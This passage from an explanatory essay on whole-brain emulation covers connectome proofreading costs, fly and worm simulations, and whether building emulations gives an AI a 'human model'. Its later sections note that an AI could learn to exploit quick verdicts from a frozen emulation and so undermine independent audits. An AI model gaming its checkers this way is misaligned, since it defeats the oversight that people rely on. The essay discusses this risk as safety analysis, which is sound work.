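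PATHFINDER made about a tenth as many errors as the previous best method on the axons in a block of mouse cortex. When Rieger and colleagues repeated the test, it left 0.79 errors per millimetre. *AxonEM Dataset* reports about 12.8 errors per millimetre in an earlier reconstruction, even after people had spent some 4,000 hours correcting it. That estimate comes from only ten axons, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the software alone is now more accurate than the earlier reconstruction was after human correction.

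Even at 0.79 errors per millimetre, an axon with 50 millimetres of branches would have about 40 errors. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains several kilometres of wiring, so it would have millions of errors at this rate, and a whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger.

Better training data might reduce the error rate further, but somebody has to check the neuron behind every real example. Rieger and colleagues therefore built MoGen, a generative model that starts with a random cloud of points and moves them step by step into the shape of a neuron fragment. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) reports that human experts could not tell these fragments from real ones. Replacing 10% of SHAPE's implausible examples with synthetic ones cut errors by 4.4%, to 0.76 per millimetre. When the team replaced half of them, the classifier did slightly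 worse than with no synthetic examples, so generated neurons can't yet replace checked ones.

### Finding synapses and identifying cells

To turn traced neurons into a wiring diagram, software has to find the synapses and assign each one to the right pair of cells. Many neurons touch without having a synapse between them, so the software has to recognise synapses by their structure in electron microscope images.

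*Specific inhibition and disinhibition in the higher-order structure of a cortical connectome* reports how accurately software detected synapses in one set of cortical data. The software found 89% of the synapses that people found, 96% of its detections were real, and it chose the right partner cells 98% of the time. For every 100 real synapses, it would find 89, connect about 87 of those correctly, and add about four that don't exist. Detection is less reliable for inhibitory synapses, which make the receiving neuron less likely to fire.

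Those errors did not invalidate the paper's conclusions, which concern patterns across the whole network. At least 94% of the connections would have to be wrong for errors to produce such patterns by chance. Copying an individual requires greater accuracy, because one person's memories may depend on exactly which synapses exist.

With LICONN, antibodies can mark both sides of a synapse directly. Tavakoli and colleagues scored synapse detection on a scale where 1 means no missed and no false synapses. Detection with antibodies scored 0.90 for excitatory synapses, and the network that predicts the marker proteins from the general stain scored 0.92 on its own test data. If the predictions work as well in new tissue, technicians can reserve antibodies for molecules that software can't predict.

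Software can also label the cells. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* describes the company's SegCLR program, which identifies cell types and the parts of a cell in a finished segmentation. Some of these distinctions are easy. Rieger and colleagues used ten simple measurements of a fragment's shape to tell axons from dendrites 99.3% of the time. Identifying the molecules at each synapse is much harder without a stain for them.

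### What the proofreaders do

According to *Autoproof* (2025), it is intractable to ensure that a whole segmentation is correct, so teams don't try to fix every error. They choose a level of completeness to work towards, based on what they want to study.

*A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* (Scheffer, Xu and colleagues, 2020) maps about 25,000 neurons in the fly's central brain. The team first fixed large merge errors, in which the software had joined separate cells. People looked at each supposed neuron, marked points that should belong to different cells, and had the software divide it again. Then they joined the largest remaining pieces, partly by following the software's suggestions. The work took more than 50 person-years.

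The later map of the male fly's central nervous system covers more than six times as many neurons but took slightly less labour. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, report that 29 proofreaders worked on it over three years. The proofreaders attached stray cell bodies to their main fibres before separating the major false merges. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026) describes another fly map, which relied on academics, paid teams and volunteers from the public. Its proofreaders started with the loose fragments that had the most outgoing connections and worked down to a cut-off of 100. This is a sensible way to get most of the wiring right quickly, but it leaves the small fragments until last, and they may never be checked.

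Maps of mammal brains are much less complete. The largest mouse map, from a project called MICrONS, covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million automatically detected synapses. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) reports that people and programs had made 1,046,656 corrections to it by September 2024. The corrections focused on the neurons that particular studies needed, so some cells are far more complete than others.

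Correcting the dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's input, took about ten minutes per cell, according to *Cell-type-specific inhibitory circuitry from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex*. The team did not systematically reattach spine heads, though earlier work suggested that 10–15% had come off. Axons took longer, and on those with thousands of outgoing synapses the proofreaders followed only some of the branches to their ends, whereas an emulation would need all of them.

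Other recent maps use automatic reconstruction with spot checks. *The songbird basal ganglia connectome* (Rother, Januszewski and colleagues, 2025) reports that an expert inspected 500 randomly chosen neurons of one type in a zebra finch's brain and found merge errors in six. Google has mapped a whole larval zebrafish brain. In a related project, researchers recorded 70,000 neurons in a living larva before scanning the same brain, and Schons reports that proofreading has been the most laborious part. The main map of human tissue is still the one Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues published in 2024, which covers a cubic millimetre of cortex.

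Software can also do some of the correcting, though cutting away a false branch is easier to automate than finding a missing one. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* describes a program that uses simple rules about shape. If a dendrite suddenly changes width, or an axon doubles back sharply towards the cell body, there is probably a merge, and the program removes everything beyond that point. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* used NEURD on the neurons receiving signals, but had people correct all the neurons sending them.

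A general AI model that can read a screen and use software might do the whole job the way a person does. *neuroglancer benchmark* describes that job at Sebastian Seung's laboratory, where proofreaders look for errors in the female fly's map and fix them through a web interface, comparing fine detail in the image with the shape of the whole neuron. The large savings in labour reported so far come from specialised networks such as PATHFINDER, not general models.

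### How much checking a whole brain needs

The labour per neuron has varied a lot between projects. The table assumes a working year of 2,000 hours. The mouse rows are forecasts by Wellcome and by Rieger and colleagues, and the other rows describe finished work.

| Tissue | Neurons | Human checking | Hours per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a fly's central brain | about 25,000 | over 50 person-years | about 4 |
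| Male fly's central nervous system | 166,700 | 44 person-years | about 0.5 |
| Human cortex fragment | 104 fully checked | over 360 hours | over 3.5 |
| Whole mouse brain, forecast in 2023 | 70 million | at least 300,000 person-years | at least 8.6 |
| Whole mouse brain, forecast with PATHFINDER | 70 million | about 3,600 person-years | about 0.1 |

The two fly maps suggest that labour per neuron fell about eightfold in five years. The forecast drop for the mouse is much larger, because Januszewski and colleagues report that PATHFINDER speeds up proofreading by as much as 84 times. They reached that figure by comparing their results on mouse axons with earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain, so nobody has yet tested it on anything close to a whole brain. The earlier estimates may also have been too low, since Schons says that a single mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more.

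Wellcome expected proofreading a mouse brain to cost $7–21 billion. Payne, citing Wellcome's report, adds about $800 million for aligning and segmenting the images, and says proofreading makes up more than 95% of the total. That is about right if proofreading costs $21 billion, but at $7 billion its share would be about 86%.

Dividing Wellcome's proofreading figure by 84 gives $83–250 million, about the same as the cost of imaging. Schons gives two current estimates for the whole map. The first is $100 million over about five years. The second assumes almost fully automated proofreading, and is in the low hundreds of millions for the first brain and tens of millions for each later one. The expected cost has therefore fallen by a factor of between twenty and a couple of hundred since 2023, but no project has yet achieved that saving. A programme at the US National Institutes of Health aims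 to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

The cost per neuron shows how far the field is from mapping a human brain. Schons estimates that it was about $16,500 for the first worm map in the 1980s and about $100 for recent work on small animals such as flies. For rodents, proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. An 84-fold saving, if it applied in full, would cut that to about $12, close to the $10 per neuron that Schons thinks a billion-dollar mouse map requires. A human map for the same total would require a cost of one cent per neuron.

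Checking all 86 billion neurons in a human brain at 3.5 hours each would take about 300 billion hours. An 84-fold saving would reduce that to 3.6 billion hours, or 1.8 million person-years. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the saving comes from a comparison with mouse estimates and the 3.5 hours covered only the part of each neuron inside the fragment, while many human axons run far beyond it.

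Estimating the labour from brain volume avoids both problems. Schons reports that PATHFINDER allows proofreading at about 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour. This is presumably the speed of a person correcting PATHFINDER's output, because it matches the forecast of 3,600 person-years for a mouse. At that speed, a human brain of 1 to 1.5 million cubic millimetres would take 15 to 22 billion hours. Ten thousand people could work 200 million hours in ten years, so the software would have to cut the labour by a further factor of 75 to 110 for them to finish in that time.

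Schons says many experts expect software to take over nearly all proofreading soon. The first human map might then cost about $100 billion, with most of the upfront expense going to microscopes.

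## How is a wiring diagram made to run as a brain?

A connectome is a static wiring diagram, so a computer can store it but not run it. To simulate a brain, researchers have to add a functional model, which specifies how a neuron's voltage responds to incoming signals, how strongly each synapse acts, and how both change with experience. A scan of dead tissue shows very little of this directly.

### One equation for a neuron

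The fruit fly has the largest brain for which researchers have both a complete connectome and a working simulation. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, gave 127,400 of its neurons the same simple rule, called leaky integrate-and-fire. For each neuron,

*dv/dt = (g − (v − E)) / T*, and *dg/dt = −g / τ*.

Here *v* is the voltage across the cell's membrane, *E* is its resting value, and *g* is the combined push from other neurons. The first equation makes the voltage drift towards *E + g*, at a speed that depends on *T*. Without input, it leaks back to *E*. The second makes the push fade over a time *τ*. Whenever another neuron fires, *g* jumps by

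*w = n × s × W*,

where *n* is the number of synapses from that neuron, *s* is +1 if they excite and −1 if they inhibit, and *W* is the strength of one synapse. If the voltage reaches a threshold *θ*, the neuron fires. It sends its own jump to every neuron it connects to, returns to its resting voltage and pauses briefly.

| Quantity | Value in the fly model | Source |
|---|---|---|
| *n*, synapses between two neurons | different for each pair | counted in the scan |
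| *s*, excitatory or inhibitory | +1 or −1 for each neuron | software's prediction of the cell's neurotransmitter |
| *E* and *θ*, resting and threshold voltage | −52 and −45 mV | earlier fly research |
| *T*, response time of the membrane | 20 ms | earlier fly research |
| *τ*, fading time of a signal | 5 ms | earlier fly research |
| Travel time of a signal, and pause after firing | 1.8 and 2.2 ms | earlier fly research |
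| *W*, strength of one synapse | 0.275 mV | tuned by the team |

A resting neuron's voltage has to rise by 7 mV for it to fire. One synapse adds 0.275 mV to *g*, but *g* decays before the slower membrane voltage can rise by that much. Solving the two equations gives a peak rise of only about 0.04 mV, so about 160 excitatory synapses would have to act together to make the neuron fire.

The scan supplies only *n* and, with some guesswork, *s*. All the other values are the same for every neuron, although real neurons differ. The team chose *W* so that strong activity in the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would drive a particular feeding neuron to about 80% of its maximum firing rate.

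### What the fly's wiring predicts

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. When Shiu's team switched on the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fired in all 100 runs with the real connectome. It fired in only one of 100 runs after they shuffled the connection strengths, so the response depended on the fly's actual wiring.

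They then compared the simulation with living flies, using light to activate 106 types of neuron one type at a time. The simulation predicted that 11 types would lift the proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. So 95% of the predictions were correct, but predicting no lift every time would have scored 87%, because only 14 types lifted the proboscis. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, the model was right 91% of the time. Excluding this experiment, the figure was 84%.

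One of the model's correct predictions would have been hard to guess from synapse counts. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae both connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the grooming neuron, and recordings from living flies confirmed this. In the simulation, three inhibitory neurons cancel the second group's signal.

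The failures mostly come from what the model leaves out. Its neurons are silent unless something excites them, so a neuron that works by releasing others from inhibition has no effect. The model also ignores the shapes of neurons, the gap junctions that join some of them electrically, and neuropeptides, which are signalling molecules that can act far beyond a synapse. It treats dopamine as an ordinary excitatory signal. The model's accuracy also depends heavily on some of its assumptions. When the team treated the neurotransmitter glutamate as excitatory instead of inhibitory, the false alarm rate in the light experiment rose from 1% to 16%.

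### How much the wiring leaves open

In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied the missing values using pairs of artificial networks. A "teacher" network stood in for the brain. A "student" network had the teacher's wiring but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as how easily they respond. They adjusted those properties until the student matched recordings from some of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also predicted the activity of the rest. Two of the teachers used wiring from real flies.

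The preprint *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* reports that wiring is often not enough to determine how a network behaves, even if the network must also perform a particular task. But recordings from a small subset of neurons can provide the missing information. The number of neurons that must be recorded depends on how many independent patterns the activity contains, not on the total number of neurons. This is encouraging for large brains, where nobody can record most of the cells, although a human brain presumably has far more independent patterns than the fly circuits tested in the preprint.

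*Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans* (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers used light to activate a worm's neurons one at a time and imaged the responses across its head, measuring 23,427 pairs of neurons. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, neurons with a direct connection were more likely to respond to each other, but many responded without one. Neuropeptides probably carried some of these signals, because the responses fell in mutant worms that couldn't release neuropeptides. The team's first attempt to predict the measurements from the connectome failed.

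A later model did much better. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* allows signals to pass only where the connectome has synapses, and learns their strengths from the recordings. Measured responses vary from worm to worm, which limits how well any model can predict them, and this model reached 92% of that limit. It also predicted responses between neurons that aren't directly connected, by passing signals through several others. Shuffling the connectome made the predictions much worse, and adding connections didn't improve them.

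The worm's wiring matters a lot once recordings have supplied the connection strengths. But the recordings came from 113 genetically identical worms, and the model describes what they have in common. An emulation of a particular person also has to capture the differences between individuals, which count as noise in this test.

### Three ways to fill in the missing values

AI can predict function from structure, as in Dalrymple's plan, after training on neurons that researchers have both recorded and scanned. Neuroscientists have shown that the two are related in the cortex, where larger synapses tend to be stronger. The method's main advantage is that the trained program could work on a dead brain whose activity nobody had recorded.

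People can do a version of this by studying the wiring. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) used the fly's visual connectome to predict that six cell types help the fly see shapes by detecting the orientation of edges. Experiments still have to test this prediction.

Fitting a model to recordings of living neurons, as in the later worm model, gives more direct evidence about the missing values. The larval zebrafish suits this approach because its brain is small and transparent. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers can image about 80% of the fish's brain at once, but usually at only 1 to 30 images per second, which is too slow to detect individual pulses reliably. Fish models that use connectome data have accurately predicted activity in a circuit that controls eye movements. Others with simulated bodies reproduce how a fish swims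 along with moving surroundings. Most of these models cover a single circuit, and none yet combines the whole connectome with the whole brain's activity.

Models of the mouse brain cover even less of it. In May 2026, the Allen Institute illustrated the state of the field with a model of 230,000 neurons in one column of the visual cortex, about 0.3% of the mouse's neurons. Another approach starts with an artificial network and adds biological features. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* found that some of these features, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, improved predictions of what happens when experimenters disturb a mouse's brain with light. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical* describes networks that start from the measured positions and wiring of mouse neurons. These networks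 do better than ordinary ones on decision-making tasks, but that doesn't show that they work like a mouse's brain.

AI can also fill the gaps by training the model to do something the real brain does. The best example is the model of the fly's motion vision in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024). The researchers wired up 45,669 simulated neurons of 64 types. They assumed that neurons of the same type share the same properties, which reduced more than a million unknown values to 734. They then showed the network film clips and adjusted those values until a small second network could estimate from the first network's activity how things in the clips were moving. The second network received activity from only one moment at a time, so it couldn't detect motion by itself.

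The team trained the network without any recordings of fly neurons, but its activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Some visual cells respond mainly to increases in light and others to decreases. The typical prediction across 50 trained versions of the model was right for all 32 cell types whose preference was already known, and the best version got 30 right. The models also identified the cells that detect the direction of motion. When the team used the real wiring but random values for the unknowns, the model still predicted light preferences well but did badly on direction.

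A model could perform well without working like a fly. In real flies, a cell type called T4c responds to upward motion. The 50 models split into one group that matched this, another in which T4c preferred downward motion, and a third in which it had no preference. Their average errors on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the downward group was only 0.4% worse than the correct one. A recording from T4c cells rules out the two wrong groups and also leads to the right predictions for two other cell types.

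Lappalainen and colleagues also studied when this method should work, using artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They made copies with the same wiring as the original network but newly trained connection strengths. When each neuron had only 10% of its possible connections, the activity of individual neurons in the copy typically had a correlation of 0.85 with the original. With 80% of the connections, the correlation fell to 0.38. Real brains have sparse connections, so this result favours using the method on them. When the copy also received rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation stayed above 0.9 at every density, which is another reason to want scans that show how strong a synapse is.

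The vision model leaves out electrical synapses, neuromodulation (chemical signals that change how whole circuits behave), and everything the visual system does apart from detecting motion. It also repeats one average wiring pattern across the eye. That may be reasonable for such a regular part of the brain, but a person's memories can't follow a repeating pattern.

### Giving the brain a body

BAAIWorm, a model of the worm *C. elegans*, connects a detailed nervous system to a simulated body with 96 muscles that moves through fluid. Each neuron is made of several compartments, so signals can differ along its length, according to National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*. The researchers adjusted the connection strengths until the neurons' electrical behaviour matched measurements. Food in the fluid stimulates the sensory neurons,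 the network moves the muscles, and the movement changes what the worm senses next.

The Center says that the model reproduces the worm's movement and that altering the model's synapses changes how it moves. Its senses are simplified, and accounts differ on whether it includes all 302 of the worm's neurons or only 136. Schons thinks that no digital worm yet crawls properly. *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) simulates only the neurons that switch the worm between forward and backward movement. The simulated activity closely resembles recordings, including the apparently random timing of the switches.

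In 2026 Eon Systems, a company that Shiu had joined, connected a simulated fly brain to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reports that the simulated fly produced several behaviours. The company's announcement, reproduced in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, says that the work builds on Shiu's published brain model and an existing simulated fly body. It also says that Shiu's model is 95% accurate, which matches the figure from the light experiment, where a high score was easy to get.

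Realistic movement is weak evidence that the brain part of such a model is right. Also in 2026, a group of neuroscientists made this point by connecting a worm's connectome to a simulated fly. They randomly assigned signals from the fly's 148 body sensors to the worm's sensory neurons, then trained an artificial network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs. The researchers thought a random network could have replaced the connectome, because the artificial network did all the learning.

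### Learning and frozen emulations

All the fly and worm models described so far simulate signals that last from milliseconds to seconds. Plasticity, the lasting change behind learning and memory, takes minutes to weeks. In the equation above, it would make the connection strength *w* change over time:

*dw/dt = P(w, a, c)*,

where *a* is the recent activity of the two neurons and *c* is the chemical state around them. A common simplified version of *P* strengthens a synapse if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens it if the order is reversed. A complete rule would also create and remove synapses. In Shiu's fly, *P* is zero, so the connections never change. An emulation like this is frozen, as Dalrymple expected uploads to be. It might keep the memories already stored in its wiring, but it can't add to them.

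Finding *P* is much harder than finding the values for fast signals. Researchers can record a small animal's brain for an hour, during which its neurons may fire thousands of times, and then scan it. To learn how a synapse changes over a week, they would have to measure its strength at the start and end and know what the two neurons it connects did in between. But a detailed scan destroys the tissue, so nobody can scan the same synapse twice. Comparing a trained animal with an untrained one is a poor substitute, because their brains differed before training began. Microscopes can follow synapses in a living brain for weeks, but only a tiny fraction of them, mostly near the surface.

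A scan of the molecules at a synapse might reveal its present strength, which results from past learning, but it might not reveal how the synapse will change next. That may depend on which genes are active in the cell and on chemical signals that came and went before death. Zanichelli's team note that recordings in every species are at least a hundred to a thousand times shorter than the animal's lifespan. Plasticity is therefore the part of the functional model that developers will most likely have to invent.

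### The objection to filling gaps by training

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that the more of an emulation developers fill in by training instead of copying from a human, the less reason there is to expect it to share human values, since the trained parts only have to work.

Benson-Tilsen imagines an emulation that behaves just like the original person for thirty seconds. Its developers couldn't find the brain's real learning rules, so they trained substitutes that learn about as well. Every new memory and habit would then form by a process that isn't human, and the emulation could gradually become an alien mind. Training makes this likely because there are many more ways to build something useful than to build something that works as a person does, and usefulness is much easier to measure. Training the emulation to imitate people would not necessarily help,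 since language models imitate people fairly well without having the same internal mechanisms.

The T4c result is a small, real example of the problem. Some networks with the right wiring and nearly the best task score still had a cell working backwards. Their developers could find the error because they knew what the real cell does. Nobody has comparable knowledge of the parts of a human brain involved in honesty or concern for others.

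The objection is weaker when a program learns a synapse's strength from recordings of real synapses, because the result is still based on biological data and researchers can test the program on synapses left out of its training. The worm model shows that fitting to recordings can make good use of the real connectome. Training on behaviour or task success gives much less assurance, because it rewards any mechanism that produces the right result. Plasticity is especially worrying, since developers have few measurements of it to fit and an error may take months to appear.

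### Learning the rules in small animals first

Zanichelli's team want researchers to learn how structure relates to function in worms, flies and zebrafish before trying to emulate a mammal. Their reason is that neural activity has to be recorded while the animal is alive, and physical limits will probably prevent anyone from recording every neuron in a mammal. The best recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain. Scanning can take as long as necessary, even for a large brain, because fixed tissue doesn't change.

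In small animals, researchers can record a brain's activity and map the same brain's wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend recording as much of one animal's brain activity as possible, disturbing individual neurons to see what each affects, and then mapping that brain's wiring and molecules. Recording alone can't show which neurons affect each other, because two may fire together when neither affects the other. Researchers would train a program on this data, test it on new animals of the same species, and later use it to fill in the missing values in a mouse or human wiring diagram.

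The plan would also help settle which details an emulation needs. Researchers could add gap junctions, neuromodulators or glia to a fly model one at a time and see whether its predictions improve. If adding one made no difference, a human project might not need to measure it.

This partly answers Benson-Tilsen, because the missing values would come from measured neurons rather than from whatever makes the emulation perform well. The strategy is weakest in going from small animals to people. Many neurons in the fly's visual system don't fire pulses, and most are so small that Lappalainen's team could treat them as single compartments. Human neurons are far larger, and signals change as they travel along their branches. Recordings from human brain slices or organoids, which Dalrymple proposed, could partly address this. But a small piece of tissue in a dish doesn't learn and remember as a person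 does over a lifetime, so the strategy is more convincing for fast signals than for plasticity.

### Cheaper emulations and what they give up

Developers could save effort by accepting a less faithful copy. The web summary by Zanichelli and colleagues sets a minimum standard for brain emulation. An emulation must include nearly all the neurons and an accurate connectome, distinguish types of cell, and run at the speed of neurons' pulses. Each neuron can be a single point with one voltage, as in Shiu's fly. The standard doesn't require plasticity, so a frozen emulation could meet it. Meeting the standard doesn't guarantee accuracy, which researchers would have to test separately.

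Point neurons take little compute to simulate because they have no shape. In a real neuron, the effect of a synapse can depend on its position and on which neighbouring synapses are active, and a point neuron leaves this out.

Researchers can also give every neuron of the same type the same properties, so that they measure a few examples and copy the values to the rest. Lappalainen's team tested how much they could simplify the cell types in this way. Merging the four subtypes of T4 into one, and doing the same for T5, did not make the model's predictions worse. Merging all the cell types into just three groups (excitatory, inhibitory and mixed) made the predictions about as poor as random values did. Some averaging is therefore safe in this part of the fly's brain, but in an emulation of a human brain it would erase any part of the person's memory or skill that depends on differences between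 neurons of the same type.

Developers would save the most work by accepting a frozen emulation, which copies only the brain's electrical activity. They would avoid the hardest measurements and wouldn't have to invent a learning rule that might slowly change the emulation's values. But thinking for more than a short time seems to require some lasting change in the brain. Benson-Tilsen expects a frozen emulation to be accurate for perhaps one to thirty seconds, but not for ten minutes.

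## Does scanning a human brain already create a human model?

Even a frozen emulation that stayed accurate for only thirty seconds could predict how the scanned person would answer a question, which is what a human model does. Hubinger and Garrabrant suggested that an AI with no human models could help build emulations. Whether their plan contradicts itself depends on where the information about the scanned person ends up.

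A scan produces data about somebody's brain, which is stored on disks. The finished emulation is a program that behaves as that person would. The AI that did the work is a separate system, with its own learnt information and sources it can look up. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant's worries about audits and bugs concern the AI. They write that keeping a system independent of information from human models would ease both problems. An audit stops being independent when the AI has information about the checker's preferences, but not when a scan of the checker's brain is on a disk the AI can't read. Kumar and Garrabrant's other two concerns, mind crime and unexpected agents, depend more on whether anything human-like is running, so they would apply to an emulation even if the AI learnt nothing by building it.

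Scanning a brain therefore doesn't by itself give the AI a human model. But the emulation is a human model, and an AI that adjusts the emulation until it behaves like the person who was scanned will probably acquire one too.

### Four tests for a human model

Kumar and Garrabrant's broad definition of a human model includes models of human values based on "real-world processes that generate expressions of those values". A brain is such a process. The definition also includes imitations of human thinking, whatever their purpose, so an imitation would count even if its developers only wanted a competent scientist.

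In their view, a human model captures what people approve of, not what they actually want. An emulation could arguably capture either. If an AI shows an emulated person a plan and records a yes or no after ten seconds, it gets a quick verdict with the usual blind spots. If the emulated person could think about the plan for a year, the answer might come closer to what they really want. A frozen emulation can't do that, so it can give only quick verdicts, which an AI can learn to exploit.

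Mutual information gives a second test. In Bensinger's transcript, Garrabrant imagines examining a partly readable AI to see whether its contents share information with things that people do. Let *A* be the AI's contents, *H* the facts about people, and *S* the uncertainty in bits. Then

*I(A; H) = S(H) − S(H | A)*.

This is how much less uncertain you would be about people if you could read everything in the AI. Donald Hobson objected that the bar was too low. Almost anything on Earth shares some information with people. A chemistry database, for example, describes molecules that also make up human bodies. Hobson preferred to count only what the AI reveals to somebody who already knows physics and other background facts about the universe, *P*:

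*I(A; H | P) = S(H | P) − S(H | A, P)*.

Later in the discussion he thought ordinary mutual information might be good enough after all, because a good deal of quantum randomness shaped human psychology. Nobody could work out the results of that randomness from the laws of physics, so an AI that contained information about them would almost certainly have got it from people.

Garrabrant said he had never meant mutual information as the actual measure. It is intractable for a large system, and he agreed that it also needs an underlying probability distribution, which nobody has. He thought the right concept might be "logical mutual information", which nobody has invented yet. The closest existing technique he could name comes from credit scoring. Developers check whether a second network can predict an applicant's race from the last layer of the scoring network, then train the scoring network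 so that the second network can't. He wanted something similar for thoughts about people, but much better.

Rohin Shah preferred a scale from 0 to 10 to a yes-or-no answer, which he thought would mislead. In his view, an AI's position on the scale depends mainly on its job. Sales and marketing require a lot of knowledge about people, while predicting protein shapes, as DeepMind's AlphaFold does, requires very little. He doubted that any useful AI would have no reason to model people, because it needs some information about what they want.

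Shah also put rough numbers on what an AI learns from people who judge its reasoning. He guessed that a physics AI might take in ten times as much information about people, while a marketing AI would take in only about 1% more. (He said he had made up the ten.)

The last test is practical access, meaning whether an AI can use the information it has to predict a person. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, developed a measure that can make this idea precise. Ordinary information theory ignores how hard it is to extract a fact from data. Their measure counts only what a particular observer can extract. Let *V* be the set of prediction methods available to the observer. The usable information that *X* provides about *Y*, in the notation of *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), is

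*I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)*.

The first term is the uncertainty about *Y* that remains when the best method in *V* can't use *X*, and the second is the uncertainty that remains when it can. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* uses encryption as an example. To someone with unlimited computing power, a coded message may be as informative as the plain text, but decrypting it increases the information that an ordinary reader can use. Xu and colleagues point out that computation can create usable information, whereas in standard information theory processing data never adds information.

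For an emulation project, *X* could be a brain scan and *Y* the person's answer to a question. Tracing and simulating the neurons would then be a kind of decryption.

### Applying the tests at each stage

None of these writers applied their tests to the stages of an emulation project, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from what they wrote. Mutual information here includes Hobson's amendment.

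| Item | Kumar and Garrabrant's definition | Mutual information with people | Shah's scale | Practical access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw images of the brain | No, only data | Very high | No score, because images do no task | Almost none |
| Weights of a segmentation network | No | Close to zero | Near 0 | None |
| Connectome file | Borderline | Very high | No score, because a file does no task | Little, until somebody has a functional model |
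| Running emulation | Yes | Very high | 10 | Complete, for anyone who can question it |
| AI that tunes the emulation's behaviour | Yes | Grows with testing | High | Considerable |

The tests' results differ most for the raw images. Anything the project later learns about this person from the scan must already be in the images, so their mutual information with the person is at least as high as the connectome's. The images take up one zettabyte, or 8 × 10²¹ bits, which is nearly half a million times as much as a connectome needs, but much of that is repetition and noise. But an AI that can't trace neurons couldn't use the images to predict even one of the person's remarks. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), which is about physics, treats the difference between what data contain and what an observer can extract as fundamental whenever computing power is limited.

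Practical access is the better guide to whether the AI is dangerous today, but mutual information is better for deciding whether to let a rapidly improving AI keep the images, because it shows what a more capable system might eventually extract.

Segmentation networks pass every test easily. *Flood-Filling Networks* (Januszewski, Maitin-Shepard and colleagues, 2016) describes an early version of the networks that trace neurons. The network's window is 33 × 33 × 17 voxels, or about a third of a micrometre across. It was trained on images of 33 small blocks of zebra finch brain, so it learnt nothing about human behaviour. Together, those blocks would fit into a cube about 6.4 micrometres wide, smaller than the cell bodies of many human neurons.

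For a human brain, developers would probably add examples of human tissue, and the network would learn what human axons usually look like. People also have to mark which voxels belong together, and their markings could carry traces of how they think. Hobson raised a similar worry about AI that imitates people solving equations, and called such traces in their answers "side channels". Garrabrant accepted that side channels exist in theory but thought a system might do great things before they mattered. Outlines of axons would probably reveal very little about the annotators, mostly their habits at blurred boundaries.

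A connectome is harder to classify. Sandberg and Bostrom treat a complete scan, and even a full database of a brain's parts, as milestones that fall short of an emulation. Nobody can predict what a person will say from a wiring diagram without rules for how the neurons respond. But those rules could come from elsewhere, and the connectome's classification would then change even though the file had not. Shiu's fly model predicted some of the fly's behaviour from the connectome and one simple equation that was the same for every neuron. If the AI working on human brains also develops the functional model, it will have both the connectome and the rules.

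All four tests count a running emulation as a human model, but mutual information can't explain why running it matters. The connectome, the functional model and the inputs already determine what the emulation will do, apart from any random noise, so running it adds no information in the ordinary sense. By that measure, an emulation stored on a disk is as human as the same emulation when it is running. "Logical" mutual information would presumably have to account for the difference.

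In a comment below Bensinger's transcript, Garrabrant says that the systems he wants to avoid include any that "perform computation indistinguishable from modeling humans". An AI that ran an emulation as a subroutine would be doing that, even if it could not identify the subroutine as an emulation.

Whether the AI that tunes the emulation contains a human model depends on what it tries to match. If it adjusts the strengths of synapses until the simulated voltages match those recorded from real neurons, it is solving a problem in physics and statistics, which would score low on Shah's scale. If it adjusts them until the emulation jokes, argues and gets annoyed as the original person did, it needs some standard of how the person behaves and has to learn which changes produce which behaviour. Kumar and Garrabrant's definition includes models based on observed behaviour, so this second AI would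 contain a human model.

How much the AI learns depends on the feedback it gets. If testers only mark each version right or wrong, each mark gives the AI at most one bit, so a million tests give at most a million bits about what the testers want. This limit doesn't apply if the AI can also read the emulation's answers. It could then study a human being by changing any synapse and observing the effect, which no psychologist has been able to do.

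### What counting bits can prove

Bit counts give a firm answer to one fear, that a network might memorise the person whose brain it has traced. A human brain has something like 170 trillion synapses. If describing each one (the cells it joins, its position, type and strength) takes about 100 bits, the connectome holds

170 × 10¹² × 100 = 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits,

or about two petabytes. Take a segmentation network with 100 million parameters of 16 bits each. Its capacity is

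100 × 10⁶ × 16 = 1.6 × 10⁹ bits,

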